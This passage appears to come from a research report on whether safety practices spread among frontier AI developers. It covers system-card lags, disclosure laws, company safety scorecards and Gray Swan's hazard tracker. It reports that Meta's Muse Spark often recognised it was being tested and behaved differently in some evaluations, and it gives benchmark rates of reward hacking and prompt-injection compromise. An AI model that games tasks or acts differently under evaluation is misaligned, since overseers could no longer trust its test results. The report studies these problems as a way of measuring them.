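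Survival analysis can also include a rival's influence. Write h(t) for the chance that a model still without a card gets one on day t, h₀(t) for its usual value, and R for the lag of the rivals' latest card. Then

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(bR).

If b were −0.02, a rival's 21-day delay would cut a company's daily chance of publishing by about a third. The equation can include other terms, such as whether a law was in force. But b can be estimated only if lags vary, and most of the known lags in 2026 are zero.

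### Cards from 2025 and 2026

The table gives a range where the publication date is uncertain. The upper limits for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 come from *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026). The paper's collection included both cards by 10 September, so each may well have appeared on launch day.

| Model | Publicly available | First card or report | Lag in days |
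|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as a preview | Mid-April 2025 | About 21 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate card | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | After 17 July, by 20 August 2025 | 9–42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 10 March 2026, to developers | 7 April 2026 | 28 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 8–28 April 2026 | 0–20 |
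| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 9 July 2026 | Undated, after launch | More than 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 0–9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 0–7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1 October 2026, first announced | By 13 October 2026 | 0–12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

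The lag between Grok 4.20's release and its system card depends heavily on which release date is used. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. AI CERTS's *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, an article from a certification vendor and not a strong source, says that xAI released the model to public developers on 10 March, which gives a lag of 28 days. But Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page says the model became generally available there on 14 April. A researcher who started from that date would record a lag of −7 days and count xAI among the prompt publishers.

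The lag for Muse Spark is uncertain because it is unclear when Meta first published the card. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the launch, but the launch-day announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), said that full results were already available in that report. Either Meta posted an earlier version on 8 April and revised it, which makes the lag zero, or the report was not yet available when Meta announced it. Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, raises the preview problem again, because the lag depends on when the first users got the mode. Meta announced on 8 April that the mode would roll out gradually, and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June, 56 days later.

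Gemini 4 Argon is similar. Google announced it at the start of October, but thezvi listed it among the releases of a week in mid-October and said it came "along with a robust safety report". The report's lag was probably close to zero if measured from wider access rather than from the announcement.

### The missing cards of spring 2025

Taken in order, the three cases from 2025 look like downward contagion. Google released its best model without a card. On 9 April Fortune reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit, so rivals could see that the consequence was some bad press. Five days later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, and in July xAI did the same with Grok 4.

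But OpenAI and Google gave different reasons, and each reason fits how the company treated its other models. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3 with a detailed card. If Google's example had made OpenAI less willing to publish, withholding o3's card would have saved OpenAI the most work and kept the most information private. Google had already released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, and Google's list of model cards doesn't include it. Google therefore seems to have treated early versions as exempt even before Gemini 2.5.

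xAI's delay also has an explanation of its own. Gallagher reports that xAI had published a draft safety framework consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a more complete one only in August, six months after its own deadline. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August and describes the tests as following that framework. xAI was late with its whole system for reporting risk, and it was already behind schedule when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

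Chance could also produce such a run. Five notable models followed Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring and summer: Llama 4, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Two had no card at launch. If each developer independently launched one model in five without a card, the chance of at least two in five would be

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.26.

The one-in-five rate is illustrative, but two missing cards would be surprising only if the true rate were much lower.

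Different definitions explain the spring of 2025 better than contagion does. Rivals may still have a weaker influence, if a company applies a narrow definition more readily after another has done so without serious consequences. GPT-4.1 outperformed some then-current models in programming, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided either way about publishing a card. The best test would be to check whether OpenAI published cards for comparable second-tier models before March 2025. Its later *GPT-5.5 Instant* card covers such a model, a companion to a larger one.

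### Which tests the cards report

A company can publish a system card on time and say very little in it, so a researcher also has to code what the cards contain. The most careful attempt so far covers chemical and biological risk. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist called STREAM. Its items include how many questions a test had, how the testers got the model to do its best, and how well human experts scored. For most tests, two analysts judged each item separately, all three authors then settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the judgments became final.

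| Report | Best-documented test, items at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 items in the overall tally, but no report met the other seven. The reports were among the most detailed of the time, so the result is weak evidence about the average card.

The omissions can change how a reader interprets a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the other three, though the experts had taken one of those tests in a harder format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later had both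 models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%, an improvement the easier format had not shown. SecureBio's recommended format came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

All three companies used a version of that virology test, but they could all have got it from SecureBio without copying one another. They also reported different details, with Google giving margins of error but no human scores, and the other two giving human scores but no margins of error. To detect spread, a researcher would have to apply the checklist to a long run of cards and check whether an item introduced by one company appears in its rivals' next cards, but not in cards the rivals had finished before it was introduced.

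The Future of Life Institute has assessed developers' dangerous-capability tests more than once for its company ratings. The July edition, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), credits Anthropic with more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk and Google with a moderate level of detail, and finds no evaluations from DeepSeek. The November edition covers new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but the same Google and Meta models as in July, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. Comparing the two editions therefore can't show whether Google or Meta reacted to what their rivals did in between.

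Length is easier to measure than content. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards from recent releases, totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's are the longest. Campsie and colleagues also call Grok 4.6, from August 2026, the first Grok model with extensive documentation, although xAI had already published cards with safety tests for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. A dataset that used their judgment would date xAI's improvement a year later than one that counted any published card.

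The purpose of xAI's cards also seems to have shifted. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI set out to assess the model's safety, under the headings of malicious use and loss of control. Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that Grok 4.5 launched without a card. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) later published one and said the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities. A dataset that recorded only publication delays would include this as a late card but would not show the apparent change in purpose.

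### Access for outside testers

An outside test carries more weight if the testers had enough time, worked on the model that the company later released, and were free to publish what they found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers rarely give outsiders access more than a few weeks before launch and almost never let them see training data or a model's internal workings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside assessors of GPT-5 received early versions as well as final launch candidates, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results.

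Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Muse Spark. Meta reported Apollo's unflattering finding that, of all the models Apollo had seen, this one most often recognised that it was being tested. In its own follow-up, Meta found signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

A model may have had outside testers even if its card doesn't mention any. The British lawmakers complained that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google then told Fortune that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested it. A researcher would have recorded outside testing when coding the August statement but not when coding the April card, although Google's practice hadn't changed. Rivals who read only the card would also have wrongly thought there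 was no outside testing.

### Whether the results support the conclusion

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, started a second site, AISafetyClaims, in May 2025 to examine companies' evaluations. It presents developers' conclusions about their models alongside the results offered as support. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he cites Anthropic's conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. He argues that Anthropic had probably not drawn out the model's full abilities, so a low score was weak evidence that it couldn't do them.

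His wider review, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI described its models as close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. o3 matched or beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it still judged the model to be below that threshold or what score would have changed that judgment. Google reported six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but did not explain which tests led to that conclusion.

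Stein-Perlman also found signs that companies' tests understate what models can do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once it counted several attempts instead of one.

He chose these examples himself, and says there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. But Reed and colleagues reached a similar result on his main point with a stricter method, finding that none of the three reports they examined stated concretely what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, later rated 412 claims from public model cards and benchmark reports and found good support for only 26.3% of the safety claims. The sample came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and a benchmark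 project called HELM, so it doesn't describe frontier developers in particular.

Companies can also change their conclusions at about the same time. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman observed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all, within about three months, begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and to base their case for safety on safeguards instead of a lack of capability. Anthropic may have made this admission easier for the others by going first, or the models may have reached the same level at about the same time. A researcher could check by giving each company's models the same biology tests. If the last model a company said lacked these capabilities scored about as well as the first one it said might have them, something other than capability, perhaps a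 rival's example, must have changed the company's conclusion.

### Legal duties and the break in the series

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card with this information can serve as the report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too small to deter companies of this size.

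The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. They can follow a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter the Commission published on 10 July 2025 (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). Under the Code, a developer gives regulators a report on the model's risks before launch, but must publish a summary only if that would help assess or reduce the risks. European rules can therefore improve a company's private reporting without shortening its publication lag.

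SB 53 directly affects the lag, so if five companies' lags all fall to zero after January 2026, the most likely reason is that they are complying with the law. Some companies may have complied early. Google published its Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day in November 2025, after California passed the law but six weeks before it took effect. xAI (2025) updated its safety framework two days before the deadline and stated that it complied with the act.

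Grok 4.20's 28-day delay and Grok 4.5's missing system card both came after the law took effect. Neither proves a violation, because a company can put the required information in another document on its website. A dataset covering 2026 onward therefore needs separate columns for the legally required report and the system card.

Laws can also produce matching content. In November 2025, when Google published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), its framework covered harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour. xAI tested Grok 4.20 for it the following spring. xAI may have followed Google, but harmful manipulation is also one of four risks that signatories to the Code of Practice must assess, and both companies had signed its safety chapter. Meta, which declined to sign the Code, does not list manipulation among the catastrophic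 risks in its Muse Spark report. This weakly suggests that the Code is the better explanation, since the comparison covers only three companies.

What companies publish beyond the legal minimum is better evidence of influence. Meta's card for Llama 4 was brief. A year later, its Muse Spark report ran to more than 150 pages, most of which no law required. Meta took several of the report's comparison figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, so its staff had read their rivals' work. But Meta had also rebuilt its AI division in the meantime, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) attributes the more rigorous approach to its models' growing capabilities. Drafts of the report or plans for it might show whether Meta based the report on its rivals' cards or only took figures from them.

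## Scorecards of company safety practices

A researcher comparing companies over several years could code every system card, policy and news report by hand. Several outside organisations already do similar work and publish a score for each company. Their scorecards rate all the companies on one scale and cover practices that system cards and release dates miss, such as whistleblower protection. But a score also depends on who did the rating, what they asked and what the company chose to tell them. A change in any of these can make companies' practices seem to become more or less alike.

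The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, which the institute chose mainly based on their models' rankings on a public leaderboard. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
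|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks; response to incidents; military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the framework identifies and treats risks, and who is responsible |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI; safety research |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; whistleblowing policy |
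| Information Sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour; voluntary pledges; lobbying |

For this edition, the staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and the press. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters rarely made public, such as how it uses new models internally. They then organized everything into grading sheets and gave these to seven outside experts in machine learning and policy.

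Each expert reviews the domains closest to their own field and gives every company one letter grade per domain. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Reviewers have no fixed weights to follow within a domain, so one may base a Governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another on legal structure. The institute averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

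If four reviewers gave a company B-, C+, C+ and C for its safety framework, the domain score would be

(2.7 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 4 = 2.33,

and a sixth of that, 0.39, would count towards the overall score. Because the six domains count equally, an indicator in a small domain matters more. The average Safety Frameworks indicator carries about 4% of the overall score, and the average Information Sharing indicator carries under 2%. Two of the Information Sharing indicators record whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could refuse both for reasons that have little to do with how carefully it tests its models.

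### Four editions of grades

The series began with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which rated six companies on 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The July 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), cut the indicators to 33 and added the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The December edition, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), added another Chinese company, Alibaba Cloud. The index added the French company Mistral in 2026.

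| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
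| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The index is supposed to appear twice a year, but at the start of December 2026 the newest edition on the Future of Life Institute's home page was still the Summer 2026 one.

All five of the frontier developers in this series improved between the 2024 and Summer 2025 editions, by 0.48 points on average. Their average rose another 0.11 over the next interval and fell 0.08 over the last. The large early rise coincides with the largest change in method, so it may not show good practice spreading through the industry. The institute used nine fewer indicators, and two of the seven original reviewers left and one joined. Without 2024 scores recalculated on the 2025 indicators, nobody can tell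 how much of the 0.48 reflects better safety practices.

### Looking for contagion in the scores

In this series, contagion would appear as one company's score following a rival's in the same direction. The four editions provide 21 score changes to examine, from six companies scored in both the first and second editions, seven in both the second and third, and eight in both the third and fourth. Only 15 of these changes belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If a reaction takes until the next edition to appear, each observation also requires the preceding change. That leaves 13 observations, too few to detect anything but a very strong effect.

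The editions are also far apart. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the last three on 24 June 2025, 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, leaving gaps of about four and a half and seven months. If a company copied a rival's practice within six weeks, the two would usually appear to have adopted it at the same time.

In the Summer 2026 edition, Meta gained 0.22 points and climbed from sixth place to fourth, while xAI lost 0.52 and fell from fourth to seventh. Their winter scores had been almost equal. Contagion alone would have moved them in the same direction, so something specific to each company must have mattered more, though contagion may still have played a part. If each company had a reaction slope of 0.25 towards the other, as in the simple race model, Meta would have gained 0.35 had xAI not changed, and xAI would have lost 0.58 had Meta not changed. Mutual influence would then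 have narrowed the gap between them, but we couldn't detect this without knowing what each would have done alone.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score barely changed. It dropped by 0.03, from just above the C+ boundary of 2.3 to just below it. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, but its grade stayed at C. If four reviewers grade each of the six domains, a company receives 24 grades, and lowering two of them by one step would reduce its score by about 0.03. OpenAI's grades fell in three domains, rose in two and stayed the same in one. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in one passage of text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

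The Safety Frameworks domain allows a more specific test, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the time between the last two editions. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and others faulted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening similar pledges. The grades do not match these criticisms.

| Safety Frameworks grade | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
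|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Anthropic's grade went up. Reviewers praised its new framework's detail and provisions for outside review, which evidently outweighed the lost promise. A researcher using these grades to look for downward contagion from Anthropic would find no initial weakening there. Meta's improvement might even look like upward contagion. The institute offers another explanation, that all five companies published fuller frameworks because American and European compliance deadlines were approaching.

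A regression on the overall scores does no better. It compares each company's change between the last two editions with its rivals' average change over the previous interval. For the seven companies with both figures, the slope is about 2.5, as if a one-point rise by a company's rivals led it to rise by 2.5 points. Without DeepSeek and Z.ai, the slope is −2.3. Both slopes come from the arithmetic described earlier, in which the rivals' average reflects the company's own past change with the sign reversed. DeepSeek and Z.ai gained the most in the winter and lost much of that gain in the summer, which produces the positive slope. Among the other five, xAI's small fall followed by a large one produces the negative slope.

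### Errors that look like contagion, and errors that hide it

Meta and xAI moved furthest apart among the frontier developers, and they were also the only companies whose participation in the survey changed between the last two editions. Meta answered for the first time, while xAI didn't answer after doing so for both 2025 surveys. The survey supplies evidence on whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models, and answering it is itself an indicator. Meta's Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D. Some of the divergence may therefore reflect what each company told the institute, but that can't explain all of it, since reviewers also criticised the content of xAI's published tests, which included no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

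Late disclosure can also make a change appear to have happened later than it did. Google DeepMind's Risk Assessment grade rose from C- to C+ between the two 2025 editions, although both covered the same flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had published its fuller report on that model on 27 June 2025, three days after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the July edition. It also answered the winter survey after skipping the summer one. A researcher working from the grades might conclude that Google improved its testing after seeing its rivals score higher in July, but Google had finished much of the relevant work before then.

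The same reviewers grade every company, so a reviewer who becomes stricter lowers all the scores. If one of four reviewers in every domain graded one grade step lower, each company's score would fall by about 0.08. That is more than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind lost in the Summer 2026 edition, so one reviewer's stricter grading could explain the small decline all three leaders share. A change of panel can have the same effect, and two of the eight winter reviewers left before the summer while one new reviewer joined. The institute could largely resolve this uncertainty by recalculating both editions using only the six reviewers who served on both panels, or by publishing the individual grades without names.

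A reviewer's beliefs about whether safety practices spread between companies may also affect the grades. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic's retreat has damaged every company's framework may give the other frameworks lower grades for that reason. The lower grades would then appear to confirm the belief.

The institute has also changed its questions somewhat with each edition. In 2026 it added incidents and military use to Current Harms. In the winter of 2025 it moved its lobbying indicator from Governance to Information Sharing, and Anthropic's Governance grade fell from A- to B- in that edition. Reviewers have generally rated Anthropic's record on legislation well, so the move may explain part of the drop.

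The winter edition also introduced a section explaining Chinese regulation to reviewers, because the institute accepted that its method had favoured the Western habit of self-regulation. One of the two new reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. DeepSeek's score then rose by 0.65 points and Z.ai's by 0.50, the largest rises of that interval. Z.ai had disclosed more about its risk assessments, but DeepSeek had not answered the survey, and its score probably rose mostly because reviewers understood its legal duties better. The scores alone therefore don't show that the two domestic competitors improved together. Reviewers' better understanding of Chinese law is not a complete explanation either, since both companies' scores fell again in the summer, when the Chinese section was still there.

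Letter grades are too coarse to show some changes. An F covers every score below 0.7. xAI already had an F for Current Harms in the winter, so its grade could not fall when reviewers cited reports that its Grok chatbot had been generating sexual images of minors. Six of the nine companies have an F in Existential Safety, and small improvements by any of them would not show in the published grades.

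Scores can hide upward contagion if reviewers' standards rise. The institute asks reviewers to judge companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. But since the winter of 2025 the grading sheets have included the European Code of Practice for reference, and in 2026 they added laws from California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers who learn that a practice is now a legal duty may stop giving credit for it. Suppose Anthropic introduces a better form of outside testing, two rivals copy it, and reviewers come to expect it of everyone. The two rivals' scores would then stay the same, and the scores of companies that changed nothing would fall. Anthropic's scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 could mean that its practices have barely changed or that they have improved about as fast as reviewers' expectations.

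### Ratings that share their evidence

Agreement between independent raters would make these errors less worrying. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks on how they identify, analyse and treat risks, and on how they assign responsibility for them. It updated its ratings in October 2025 and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, and in the July 2025 edition it also took its assessment of the frameworks from SaferAI. The institute's own reviewers did all the scoring in later editions, but SaferAI supplied evidence for the 2026 grading sheets.

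If both organisations marked a company down in the same summer, they might have been reacting to the same SaferAI notes, and an omission in those notes would affect both ratings. The change in how the institute used SaferAI's work may also have affected its own grades from one edition to the next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received better framework grades in the winter of 2025 than in the summer. Google DeepMind's grade rose by a full point, from D+ to C+, though the company had also revised its framework in the meantime.

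AI Lab Watch is largely Zach Stein-Perlman's own work. He scored companies in several categories and gave each category a weight, so that the total is

(weight of category 1 × score in category 1) + (weight of category 2 × score in category 2) + …

A reader can see why a total changed, which is impossible with the institute's confidential grades and unspecified weights. If a company improves by 10 points in a category weighted at 20%, its total rises by 2 points. Having a single author also avoids changes in a panel, but any change in his weights or opinions affects every company's score. For example, giving safety research more weight would raise the scores of all the companies that publish a lot of it, making it look as though they had improved together.

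The site was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it doesn't cover the changes of 2026, including Anthropic's rewritten policy and Meta's long report on Muse Spark. It also isn't independent of the AI Safety Index, which uses the site's list of companies' safety research as evidence in the Existential Safety domain. The institute has added newer research and companies that the site didn't cover, but both ratings still use the same list for companies' older research.

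Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) draws on more separate evidence and covers a narrower subject. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, computation used and effects after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the average scores as 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Treated as a single series, these averages suggest that openness spread from 2023 to 2024 and secrecy spread over the following year.

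The 2025 edition, however, added indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and rated xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. xAI scored 14, but removing it from the 13 companies would raise the average only to about 42, so its inclusion explains little of the 18-point drop. The new indicators may explain much more, but separating their effect from a real change would require rescoring the 2024 documents on the 2025 indicators.

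A transparent company is also not necessarily a safe one. IBM leads the 2025 ranking with 95 points, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all fall in the middle. Those five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and their scores could be similar because members copy each other or because they are all large companies with similar commercial secrets to protect. CRFM finds that the five developers that release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are more transparent on average than the eight that do not, which also shows how much a company's type affects its score.

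### Whether a scorecard changes the companies it rates

A scorecard might itself cause practices to spread. In the two-page summary of the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It promoted its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) with a video about driving a "race to the top".

A scorecard is a channel for contagion if a company improves because the ranking puts it behind a rival that has just improved, but a common shock if the company improves because any low grade is embarrassing. Companies whose rank changed while their own score stayed the same would help distinguish the two, but the series has no clear example. Z.ai, for instance, fell from fourth to sixth between the first two editions, but its score also fell.

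Survey participation is the clearest sign that companies take notice of the scorecards. In July 2025, three of seven companies (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) answered the survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in the winter. Cumming (2025), announcing the winter results in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it "a win for transparency" that five companies had taken part "for the first time", although three of them had also answered in July. The winter report urged Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the next survey, but only Meta did. xAI dropped out, so the number of companies answering stayed at five, while the number rated rose to nine.

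Filling in a questionnaire takes a company little effort and counts towards its score. Changes that the institute specifically requested are better evidence. In July 2025 it told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies in full "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". A year later, Anthropic had published its policy in full. Google DeepMind and Meta had only described their policies in the survey or published related material, and xAI had no published policy.

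Anthropic's decision could be a case of upward contagion from OpenAI through the scorecard. There are other explanations. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, and it took effect that year. OpenAI had published its own policy only after the press revealed that it had made departing staff promise not to criticise the company. To find out whether the index made a difference, a researcher would need to know when and why Anthropic began preparing its policy for publication.

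More demanding recommendations had less effect. In July 2025, the institute asked Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks, and neither had done so by July 2026. It had also publicly praised Anthropic, and given it a better grade, for running the only trial with human participants that measured how much a model might help someone make a biological weapon. No rival copied this, and by the winter reviewers noted that Anthropic's latest assessment lacked such a trial too. In the Summer 2026 edition, no company had run one on the flagship model under review. Such trials are slow, which may have mattered more to Anthropic than the grade.

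A stronger test would compare changes in practices that the institute grades with changes in similar practices that it does not. The 2026 edition of the index allows one such test because it added indicators for military use and incident response. A researcher could score companies' earlier conduct on those two indicators and see whether it improved faster after the indicators were added. Companies may still have adjusted beforehand if they knew the new indicators were coming.

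### Testing the models directly

Testing the models instead of grading the companies avoids some of these problems. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. The results also don't depend on a company's willingness to fill in surveys.

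One benchmark, from Gray Swan, measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear to have completed a task. Gray Swan gives each model 25 ordinary scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the model cheated. The table combines Gray Swan's own figure for Gemini 4 Neon with launch results reported by iAfrica, which relied on TechCrunch.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
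|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google's two models differ much more than the companies' letter grades do. Google also did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Combining the two benchmarks into one score would hide that Google led on one hazard and trailed badly on another. A study of contagion needs separate scores, because a company may copy a rival's defence against one hazard and nothing else.

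The percentages also depend on the number of attempts allowed, which differs between benchmarks. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail within a single attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts would be about 19%, so the 1.4% can't be compared with Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection.

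Gray Swan has potential conflicts of interest. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests, and its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't easily check whether they happen to suit one developer's models.

The tests measure how a model behaves, and good behaviour can have several causes. Gemini 4 Neon may cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash because Google trained it against cheating, because a more capable model can complete more tasks without shortcuts, or because Google adopted a method from a rival. Google released both models before the tracker launched, so publicity from the tracker can't explain the difference. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's newer fast and cheap model, would be a fairer comparison with Flash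 than the larger Neon.

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Its launch results can serve as a baseline for testing whether it does, if Gray Swan keeps running the same questions on new models. If publishing scores leads companies to improve, Google and xAI should improve faster on reward hacking than on equally difficult hazards for which Gray Swan publishes no score.

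## Safety policies and pledges traced by date

Release dates and scores show what a company did but rarely why. Researchers can look for the reasons one decision at a time using process tracing, a method that political scientists and historians use on single cases. They split a causal claim into steps, work out what evidence each step should have left, and search the records for it. For example, if a practice spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic must have changed it, people at OpenAI must have learned of the change before they decided, and that knowledge must have affected their decision.

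Some traces count for much more than others. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped a safety test. An OpenAI draft that lacked the test before Anthropic dropped it would refute the claim that OpenAI was following Anthropic, but evidence that Anthropic moved first would show only that the claim is possible. Methodologists call this check on the order of events a hoop test. Minutes showing that OpenAI's managers dropped the test to keep up with Anthropic would be a "smoking gun": they would nearly prove the claim, but their absence would mean little, since companies seldom publish minutes.

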